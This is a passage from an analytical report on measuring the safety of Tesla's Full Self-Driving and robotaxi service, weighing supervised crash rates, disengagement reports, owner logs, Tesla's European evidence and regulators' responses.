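The objection therefore largely holds for Waymo. Removing its operators would have multiplied contacts by about 2.6, not a thousand, so the operators were not hiding anything like System A. But we know this from the replays, and could not have learned it from the supervised record alone.

The method depends on Waymo's proprietary models of human reactions, which in this study gave one fixed response to each situation, although a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. The replay also covers only a few seconds after a disengagement. If an FSD owner takes over a block before a difficult junction, as many do, the simulation will end before the car reaches the place where the software might have made an error. The method also never replays errors that the driver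 didn't notice and that, by luck, had no consequences.

### When the joint rate is the right measure

A second objection is that Tesla sells FSD as a supervised product, so people should judge the software and the driver together. This is right for deciding whether customers may use it today, since a pedestrian is no worse off if the driver braked instead of the software.

Tesla presents much of its European evidence in this form. Its engineering fleet covered over 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. With 95% confidence, this rules out only rates worse than about one such collision per 265,000 miles. System A, with its excellent supervisors, would have had a 67% chance of producing the same result. Tesla also reports over 230,000 tests at individual traffic lights, roundabouts, crossings and similar features in six cities, with no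 safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%, which still allows for up to 2,300 failures. These tests are more informative about the software because they record how it handled each feature, not only whether the car crashed.

A joint rate measures how the software performs with particular drivers. If the drivers of System A become slightly less attentive and catch 99% of errors instead of 99.9%, their crash rate rises tenfold, to one per 200,000 miles. If System B's drivers decline by the same 0.9 percentage points, their crash rate rises by only 9%. A regulator choosing between the two should strongly prefer System B despite the identical joint rates, because its safety depends much less on drivers being consistently attentive. The software error rate therefore matters even for a product that will always be supervised.

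Relaxing supervision because the joint rate is good would also be a mistake. Musk came close to making it in his remark about texting. If the safety statistics he had in mind were supervised crash rates, they came from drivers whom Tesla still required to watch the road.

### California's disengagement reports

The number of miles between interventions is an appealing measure of the software because interventions are much more common than crashes. California collected the best-known public figures. From 2014, it required companies testing automated cars to report every year how often a test driver had taken over because the technology failed or because safe operation required "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rules did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation". Two companies with identical software could report different numbers if one read the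 rules more broadly.

The definition alone can greatly change the figure. Schwall and colleagues counted every time the automated mode went off, for any reason. If the 29 simulated contacts came from less than 0.1% of these disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. They estimated that the same cars would have gone about 130,000 miles between contacts without the operators' interventions.

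Disengagement counts can also be too low. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that when one sensor fails and another part of the system compensates, or when nobody detects a failure and no crash follows, the company may have nothing to report. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that drivers sometimes intervene for no good reason and sometimes overlook a real danger. They also warn that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety gives companies a reason to improve the rate rather than safety itself. The easiest way to improve the rate is to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Zhao and colleagues still consider the counts useful for planning tests, and near misses useful for finding faults before they injure someone.

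California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) states that the state's disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. Comparing one company's figures from year to year is only a little safer. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group opposed to Uber's robotaxi plans, pointed out that the average for Nuro, an Uber partner, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The average can't show whether the software got worse or Nuro moved to harder streets, tried out new components or told its drivers to be more careful.

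The reports contain almost no data on FSD, because California excluded systems below Level 3. According to CBT News, Tesla recorded only 562 autonomous test miles in the state from 2016 through 2025, and none since 2019.

California ended disengagement reporting in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies now report mileage, crashes, system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic lanes and, during testing, hard braking. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), braking counts if it exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second, reduces speed by at least 3 m/s, and happens on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. In the earlier example,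 the car's 4 m/s² braking for a shadow would not count, even on a faster road.

The new category of system failures covers takeovers after a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes takeovers caused only by a test driver's nerves, so the new count may be cleaner than the old one. But if every component is working and the software misjudges a gap, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The new count may therefore miss many such misjudgements, which are the errors a supervisor most needs to catch.

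The rules also require an ordinary-sized car to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can get a permit to run without one. System A would have a 97.5% chance of completing those miles without a crash, while its drivers corrected about 50 errors. Without a driver, it would crash every 2,000 miles. The department also reviews the company's safety case and operating data, and would have to rely on those to recognize that System A is unsafe.

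### Owners' logs and "no intervention" videos

Some FSD owners pool their own logs online, and these are the only large public source of FSD intervention counts. They have the same problem of definition. One owner records every press of the accelerator, while another records only moments that felt dangerous. Most logs separate "critical" interventions from the rest, which helps, but the owner has to judge what would have happened without the intervention, usually while still driving and without simulations like Waymo's.

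How much a driver tolerates before taking over distorts reliability figures more than how those figures are defined. Suppose FSD does 20 things in 1,000 miles that might make a driver take over, and exactly one of them would end in a crash if the driver did not intervene.

| Driver | Interventions | Miles per intervention | The dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 50 | Caught |
| Relaxed | 4 | 250 | Caught |
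| Inattentive | 3 | 333 | Missed |

The software is the same in every row, but the driver who may crash has the best figure. Miles per intervention will also rise for an owner who relaxes over a year, even if the software hasn't improved, and the owner may well attribute the increase to the latest update.

Owners who keep logs are probably more enthusiastic and better informed than most, and like other drivers, they tend to leave the software off where they expect it to fail. A log can still measure progress on a particular route if the same person drives it with the same rules for each new version, since this keeps most of the distortions constant.

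A "no intervention" video is even weaker evidence. If FSD needs an intervention every ten miles on average, about one 30-mile drive in 20 will need none. If a hundred owners filmed such drives, about five would get flawless videos, and viewers would mostly see those five. A 3,000-mile trip with no interventions is much stronger evidence, but even if nobody selected it for its result, it would show with 95% confidence only that FSD needs no more than about one intervention per 1,000 miles. Most of those miles would also be on highways.

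Filming may make a driver slower to intervene, as perhaps happened with Scott Woods and the road worker. Some people don't count pressing the accelerator as an intervention, so viewers should also check whether the driver did that.

These videos show that the software can complete a given route. That is useful to know and would have been remarkable in 2020, but it describes only the best case.

### Tesla's robotaxis

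Tesla's robotaxi service is a more direct test, because Tesla moved the supervisor out of the driver's seat and later out of the car. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began running some cars without staff aboard. By November it was running cars without staff in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had someone in the driver's seat.

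The early record looked poor at first. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes from July to November 2025, all with a monitor in the car. By mid-February 2026 the total had reached 14, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) compared these crashes with roughly 800,000 paid miles and cited Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate.

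That multiple depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla has to report even very slight contacts to NHTSA, while a human driver who scrapes a bollard usually doesn't report it. Electrek estimated that human drivers crash about once per 500,000 miles if only police-reported crashes count, and closer to once per 200,000 miles if unreported ones are included. The robotaxis' crash rate looks almost nine times as high as the first figure and about three and a half times as high as the second. Both baselines probably miss some contacts at walking pace, so the true multiple was probably lower still. But these crashes happened despite a monitor who could intervene, though with less control than a driver with a steering wheel and pedals.

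Since then Tesla has published mainly the miles driven with nobody aboard. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's July 2026 claim, in which the word "notable" could exclude many incidents. The total had passed one million by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), after Tesla had removed the monitors from most cars outside the Bay Area.

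Tesla's safety report brings the count to 3.1 million miles as of 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) compares the report's results with Tesla's estimate of what human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The last column gives the chance that human drivers would also have recorded zero, assuming Tesla's estimates are right.

| Event | Robotaxis | Expected from human drivers | Chance of zero for human drivers |
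|---|---|---|---|
| Collision injuring someone | 0 | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Collision setting off an airbag | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The zero count for pedestrians and cyclists is weak evidence so far, since human drivers would probably have recorded zero too. The zero count for injuries is strong evidence if the comparison is fair. By the same estimates, human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of injuring nobody over the 380,000 miles that Tesla advertised in July, so the evidence has become much stronger in three months.

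Tesla's method counts an injury only if the robotaxi struck first, which partly determines whether the comparison is fair. It excludes a case in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. That exclusion seems reasonable, but the same rule would exclude injuries when a robotaxi brakes for a shadow and gets hit from behind, and such braking is one of the errors most likely to injure other people. The human estimate would need the same filter, and it should come from similar streets, because the robotaxis stay off highways.

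NHTSA's count is less flattering but broader. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found 43 robotaxi reports in the agency's database for automated driving, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). One Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel, drove into a water-filled pothole in a car park. A pickup truck rear-ended another that had stopped in traffic.

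Nobody outside Tesla can turn these reports into a proper crash rate. The 43 reports include crashes with monitors aboard, such as the pothole crash, but the 3.1 million miles exclude all monitored driving. Since July, reports have roughly doubled while driverless mileage has grown eightfold. That comparison exaggerates any progress, because many of the driverless miles replaced monitored ones and total mileage grew by much less. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues instead that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles. Tesla would have to publish the miles and crashes for each kind of supervision to settle the question.

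| Arrangement | Who can correct the car | Miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, June 2025 to early 2026 | Monitor in nearly every car, remote staff | About 800,000 paid miles | 14 reports |
| Driverless, 22 January to 18 October 2026 | Remote staff only | 3.1 million | Not published separately; no injuries by Tesla's rule |
| Cybercab test cars, September 2026 | Test driver at the wheel | Not published | 4 reports, 2 with injuries |

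The test cars in the last row have steering wheels, and Tesla files their crashes under Level 2, in the same database as crashes of its customers' cars. One test car collided with another car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. AutoGuide reports that Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four crashes as confidential, so it is unclear whether the software, the test driver or someone else caused them. Whatever the cause, a count of robotaxi crashes leaves out some of the faster driving in Tesla's programme.

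The driverless cars still get human help. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026), relaying Electrek, describes five crashes that happened after a remote operator took control. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin could not get the car to move, so a remote operator took over and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In August 2026, another operator touched a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while trying to get past a concrete mixer in Dallas. In the model, these crashes belong in *b* because a person was driving. To its credit, Tesla includes them in its own count.

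Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators step in. If they only free cars that have already stopped, they catch few dangerous errors, and the driverless record is close to what the software would achieve alone. If they watch the cars continuously and can stop them, they are doing part of the supervisor's job from an office. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software but do not drive. They have a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, which Waymo said it had never used outside training.

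Despite these gaps, the driverless miles show roughly how high the crash rate could be. Even if all 43 reports had come from cars with nobody aboard, the rate would be one crash per 72,000 miles, apart from any recent crashes not yet in the database. Over the same 3.1 million miles, System A would have crashed about 1,550 times and System B about 15. In the areas where it runs, the robotaxi software clearly crashes far less often than System A would. No number of supervised miles could have shown this as plainly. Waymo has far more evidence of this kind, with 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025.

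The result does not apply to the FSD in customers' cars. Tesla chooses which streets the robotaxis use, keeps them off highways and can send remote help, while a customer can switch FSD on in a town where Tesla has never tested it. A crash count also leaves out errors that have not yet caused a crash. In October 2026, NHTSA was reportedly looking into allegations that the robotaxis ignore school-zone speed limits, an error that a supervising driver could have corrected by braking.

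## What published crash statistics show about supervised driving

FSD in customers' cars has a far longer crash record than the robotaxis, but all of it comes from supervised driving. The most detailed account is in evidence Tesla prepared for European regulators. Between January and October 2025, cars in North America with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer drove 1.9 billion miles on FSD and had 382 major collisions. Tesla reports that this is 40 to 69% fewer per mile than in comparable Teslas driven by hand, depending on the type of road.

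### Tesla's comparison with its own cars

Tesla uses two comparison groups of manually driven Teslas. The first has active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The second lacks them and consists mainly of early Model S and Model X cars.

A *major* collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A *minor* collision sets off no such restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a collision as happening on FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it, even if the driver turned it off by braking just before the impact.

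The table shows major collisions per million miles. Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads are mostly residential.

| Road | Major collisions on FSD | Rate on FSD | Rate by hand, with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
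| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

Minor collisions were 48 to 59% less frequent with FSD engaged. Major collisions were 71 to 90% less frequent than in the early cars that lack active safety features. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

Accounting for road type lowers the estimated reduction in major collisions from 61% to 49%, because 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manually driven miles. At the manual rate for each road type, the FSD miles would have produced about 750 major collisions, rather than the 382 recorded. At the overall manual rate, they would have produced about 970.

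Tesla acknowledges it did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that these factors may influence when people switch FSD on. It calls the results "observational associations", not estimates of what FSD causes. It also lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates, so the table compares a person supervising software with a person driving alone.

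The cars may differ too. Tesla limits the FSD group to Hardware 4 but mentions no such limit for the manual group, which presumably includes many older cars and many owners who never paid for FSD.

Another Tesla study, of lane changes in October and November 2025, avoids this problem by using only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, FSD had one minor collision per 20 million lane changes, while the same kind of car driven by hand had one per 200,000. This hundredfold difference is hard to believe, because FSD only halved minor collisions on highways overall. One possible explanation is that drivers took over during lane changes that were going wrong. Tesla doesn't explain how it classified lane changes that the software began and the driver finished.

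Tesla reports that the rate of major collisions on FSD fell by 43% on urban collectors between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. The FSD rate on highways rose by 17%, which could easily be chance because there were only 29 such collisions in 2024. Tesla argues that FSD is becoming safer and more reliable, pointing to falling disengagement rates, but the study it cites for those rates covers only driver fatigue.

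Better software could explain the fall in collisions, but so could new owners who supervise more carefully or use FSD on easier streets. Reuters reported that two large screens in Tesla's Utah labelling office displayed the miles between driver interventions. A former employee recalled that the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. This is one person's memory of an imperfect measure, and Tesla has not published the data needed to settle the question.

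### How easy miles can make equal systems look unequal

Even on a single type of road, some miles are more dangerous than others. An urban collector road is easier to drive on a dry Sunday morning than in the rain when school ends. Drivers often switch the software off where they expect trouble, so those miles are counted as manual driving.

Suppose a driver using FSD and a driver without it are equally safe. Both have 0.3 major collisions per million easy miles and 1.8 per million hard miles. They differ only in how many hard miles they drive.

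| | Driven by hand | On FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Easy miles | 140 million | 190 million |
| Collisions on easy miles | 42 | 57 |
| Hard miles | 60 million | 10 million |
| Collisions on hard miles | 108 | 18 |
| All collisions | 150 | 75 |
| Collisions per million miles | 0.75 | 0.375 |

FSD appears to halve the collision rate, although it makes no difference on any given mile. The two totals almost exactly match the rates Tesla reports for urban collectors.

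However, the choice of miles has to be extreme to produce this result. Hard miles must be six times as dangerous as easy ones and make up only 5% of FSD driving, compared with 30% of manual driving. If they are three times as dangerous and make up 15% of FSD driving, the apparent reduction is only 19%. Easy miles therefore probably account for part of Tesla's result, but they could account for all of it only if drivers almost never use FSD in the most dangerous conditions.

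In Tesla's figures, European owners driving by hand without FSD, in Teslas with active safety features, had 38 to 45% fewer major collisions per mile than North American owners doing the same. Differences in roads, traffic and drivers thus produced a gap about as large as the one Tesla reports for FSD on most types of road.

Tesla argues that FSD in North America is safer than manual driving even in Europe. For newer cars, major collisions were 43% less frequent with FSD on arterials and 16% less frequent on urban collectors, but there was no significant difference on highways or local access roads. The comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage because driving is more dangerous in North America, but it is also poor evidence of how FSD will perform on European roads.

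### The European test miles

Customers in Europe could not yet use FSD, so Tesla had to rely on its own test fleet for direct evidence from there. The fleet drove 793,000 miles under the supervision of trained drivers, and Tesla attributed no collisions to FSD.

The true collision rate can be above zero even when no collisions are recorded. If the rate is *p* collisions per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* reaches 3. With 95% confidence, *n* miles without a collision therefore rule out only rates above 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 793,000 miles, the limit is about one collision per 265,000 miles. Elsewhere in the same evidence, Tesla gives the distance as 993,940 miles, which would lower the limit to one per 331,000.

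Ordinary European owners driving by hand on the same mix of roads as the test fleet would have had about one major or minor collision in a million miles, with roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. The test fleet would need to drive about 12 million miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that FSD has major collisions no more often than these owners.

The trained supervisors may also deserve much of the credit. Tesla's staff drove another 1.95 million miles in Europe by hand, to collect training data, and had no collisions either. Ordinary owners would have had about a 10% chance of driving that far without a collision. Since the trained drivers avoided collisions with and without the software, their record shows little about what the software added.

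Tesla also recorded drivers' interventions on difficult test routes in six cities, which its staff drove 611 times, covering about 14,000 miles in all. FSD failed a test at a junction, crossing or other feature if the safety driver had to disengage the software to keep the car safe or legal. It failed 2,267 tests, although Tesla classes none of these failures as safety-critical. At traffic lights it failed 846 tests, about one in 40.

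One disengagement may count as several failures, such as at a junction with both a traffic light and a crossing. But the traffic-light failures alone amount to one intervention every 17 miles. Tesla chose these routes for their difficulty, so an ordinary drive would need fewer interventions. Even so, the same programme recorded no collisions while its drivers intervened every few miles.

The test fleet's record of automatic emergency braking, which activates when the car detects an imminent collision, also suggests that supervisors prevent dangerous situations. The table shows activations per million miles on local access roads.

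| Region | Driven by hand | On FSD |
|---|---|---|
| North America, customers | 344 | 56 |
| Europe, customers by hand, Tesla staff on FSD | 654 | 683 |

FSD appears to cut emergency braking by 84% in North America, but there is no reduction in Europe. Tesla argues that the European figures show the software's true performance because it trains its test drivers there to give as little input as possible. If so, North American customers may be braking before the emergency system has to, which would make the software look better than it is.

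This is only a possibility, because the European figure is based on 37 activations in 54,000 miles, some of them with older software, and European residential streets are often narrower. On the other types of road, the test fleet had far fewer activations than European customers driving by hand.

### The claim that FSD is seven or ten times safer

Tesla advertises much more impressive figures in the United States than those it prepared for Europe, and the method behind them is weaker. In July 2025, its chief financial officer said a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November, Tesla changed its method and began to claim seven times fewer major collisions than the average American driver. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing.

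The largest error Reuters identified was a mismatch in crash severity. Tesla counted crashes of its own cars that set off an airbag, but for everyone else it counted crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. Many crashes that require a tow are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also include airbag crashes, so Tesla could have used the same measure for both groups. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, did this for Reuters and found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, not ten. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

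Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other flaws remain. The ten-times figure also included Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways. Tesla removed Autopilot from the seven-times figure, but that figure still compares crashes of different severity. The European evidence avoids this problem by counting airbag crashes in both groups.

The age of the cars also affects the comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so most of the cars in the comparison lack safety features that are now common. In Tesla's own data on manual driving, its early cars without active safety features have two to three times as many major collisions per mile as its newer ones. Owners of the early cars may also drive differently, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

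*New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) proposes comparing newer Teslas with FSD on and off. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD on and 5 million with manual driving and active safety features. The FSD figure is 1.8 times the manual one, whereas Tesla gets a ratio of 5.9 by comparing FSD with the average American car. The lower ratio means about 44% fewer major collisions per mile, almost identical to the 45% reduction in the European evidence.

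Koopman doesn't accept the 1.8 figure either, because the drivers and places may differ. Tesla's total FSD mileage came to only about 2,200 miles per equipped car in the United States, so a minority of owners or trips must account for most of the distance. People who pay for FSD may be older and more careful than other drivers, or live in areas with better roads.

Tesla argues that its pre-2014 cars are a fair substitute for the average American car because they are about the same age. Koopman points out that off the highway these old Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions, while the average car went 505,000. He suspects that better drivers, easier surroundings or missing crash reports explain the difference. But the two figures also cover crashes of different severity. If the threefold correction applied, the average car would go about 1.5 million miles between airbag crashes,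 twice as far as the old Teslas. The correction is a rough overall figure that may not hold for a single type of road, but with or without it, the two crash rates differ too much for the old Teslas to be a good substitute.

Koopman also checked Tesla's highway baseline against federal data. In Tesla's figures, the average American car crashes 2.97 times as often off the highway as on it. NHTSA reports that the death rate is 1.92 times as high in rural areas as in urban ones. Koopman multiplies the two and finds a 5.7-fold discrepancy, which in his view far exceeds any safety advantage that Tesla claims for FSD.

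This check doesn't work. City streets can have more crashes than rural roads but fewer deaths, because speeds are lower, so both of the original figures could be correct. Many rural roads also aren't highways in Tesla's sense. Koopman has a stronger objection, which is that Tesla has not clearly defined a highway. In one Pennsylvania dataset, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate of the turnpike. If Tesla included more of these highways in the manual group than in the FSD group, FSD would look safer than it is.

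The five-second rule is also disputed, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of the driver-assistance software being on. A driver who takes over from a confused car may need more than five seconds to recover. But a car at 30 mph travels a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so the longer period would also include crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. The longer period would have to add about 370 major collisions to the 382 that Tesla counted to erase the difference in the European evidence. That seems unlikely, though a smaller number could noticeably reduce the advantage.

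Finally, a crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Missing reports would distort a comparison with the average American car, whose crashes are counted from federal records. They matter less when both groups are Teslas, because both would lose reports in the same way unless crashes on FSD are more violent.

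### Insurance claims and other independent evidence

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they cover a car's driving in both easy and hard conditions. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models. They found little evidence that adding partial automation to features such as automatic braking prevented more crashes. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature rather than a safety feature, and Koopman sees nothing in Tesla's report that contradicts this conclusion.

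The Nissan and BMW systems were much simpler than FSD and did not drive on city streets, so the finding does not show whether FSD prevents crashes. Insurers also usually know whether a car has such a system but not whether it was on.

Koopman notes that Teslas as a whole have unimpressive insurance records for injury and medical claims, but this is weak evidence about FSD. The European evidence counts North American miles driven by Hardware 4 cars on FSD and by all newer Teslas by hand, and FSD accounts for about 7% of that total. If FSD halved crashes on the FSD miles, total crashes would fall by less than 4%, and ordinary differences between owners could easily hide that.

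Tesla's figures suggested that its cars crashed much less often on Autopilot than when people drove with active safety features alone. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found that most of this advantage disappeared when he adjusted for Autopilot's heavy use on freeways, and the rest disappeared when he adjusted for drivers' ages.

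Goodall had to estimate the effects of road type and driver age from other sources because Tesla did not publish the details. His result concerns Autopilot, and the newer FSD figures already separate road types. However, they do not adjust for driver age, so part of his criticism still applies.

Waymo's comparisons are more closely matched. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhoods where its cars drive. It counts the same outcomes for both groups, such as crashes that set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. It also works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Koopman cites Waymo's claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes and calls its human benchmark much more nuanced than Tesla's.

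Waymo's crash rate is in one respect easier to compare fairly with that of human drivers. Its cars drive themselves on every trip, so nobody inside switches the software off when it starts to rain. Comparing crash rates on the same streets therefore removes much of the bias, although Waymo still decides where and when its cars operate.

Tesla could account for drivers choosing when to use FSD by comparing each owner's total crash rate, with FSD on or off, before and after the owner gains access to it. The rate should fall if supervised software prevents crashes, but it will stay the same if owners merely move their easy miles to FSD. Tesla would need to compare those owners with similar ones who had not gained access during the same months, so that it did not credit the software with a drop in crashes caused by a mild winter. It already collects the mileage and collision records that such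 a study would need.

### How the figures reached regulators

Tesla also sent its American claims to European authorities. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, published in June 2026, is based on correspondence obtained through public records requests. In November 2024, Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators a presentation with the seven-times claim and a claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives.

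The 32,000 figure is based on the assumptions that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles and freight trucks, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. It therefore has the same errors as the seven-times claim, plus a new one.

RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that RDW said it had not relied on any data submitted by Tesla. This is hard to reconcile with RDW's explanation from the same month, which refers to "the Tesla data used by the RDW". RDW says in that explanation that it validated how Tesla collected the data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. Tesla also describes an audit of its collision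 data, carried out with RDW over several months.

The published explanation is more believable and a better defence. A regulator can reasonably use a manufacturer's data if it checks them. But even if an audit confirms that Tesla counted its collisions correctly, that doesn't show that FSD caused the difference between the groups. RDW's narrower conclusion, that FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, does not compare it with driving by hand.

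RDW's later statement that Dutch cars had covered 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents" is hard to interpret without a definition of "relevant". If the software was on throughout and the roads were similar to those in Tesla's European tests, about 13 collisions, three of them major, would be expected at FSD's American rates. Either the system has done far better in the Netherlands than in America, or RDW does not consider most collisions relevant.

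The American figures have clearly influenced the debate in other countries. Reuters found that a Greek regulator had cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a significant drop in accidents, though the ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla. Tesla owners sent the company's statistics to Norwegian officials, one of whom replied that the figures were "self-produced" and hard to match with official accident data. Swedish regulators said they would look beyond headline numbers.

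U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine the claims. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they object to the mismatch in severity, the age of the comparison cars, the five-second rule and the missing crash data. They take these criticisms from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter does not independently confirm them. The senators also suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading comparison on purpose, which is possible, but they infer this from the availability of a better comparison, and that does not prove intent.

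The senators' letter is more useful on what NHTSA does not collect. The agency requires companies to report crashes but not the miles driven or the number of cars in use, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its data. Tesla also routinely withholds details of FSD crashes as confidential, which the senators say no other company does. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA says it designed the reporting system to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies.

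The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to approving FSD on the present evidence. On 12 June 2026, ETSC (2026) wrote to the transport ministers of every EU country that had not yet accepted the Dutch approval. It asked whether anyone had independently shown that FSD improves safety without introducing new risks. It also asked how regulators had assessed overreliance during months of ordinary use rather than on a test track. Data from Tesla's test fleet don't measure overreliance in ordinary use, because trained staff supervised the cars.

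ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* calls for benefits beyond those of crash-avoidance features that are already mandatory, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla's evidence cannot meet this standard. Its comparison with newer manually driven cars directly addresses whether FSD adds such benefits, but cannot separate the effect of FSD from drivers' choices about when to use it.

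Antonio Avenoso, ETSC's director, urged ministers to wait for "credible safety evidence from Dutch roads" (Avenoso, in *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*). A spokesman suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for an independent check. RDW already receives monthly reports from Tesla. If RDW published every collision and the miles driven with FSD on and off on each type of road, researchers could begin that check without waiting for Tesla.
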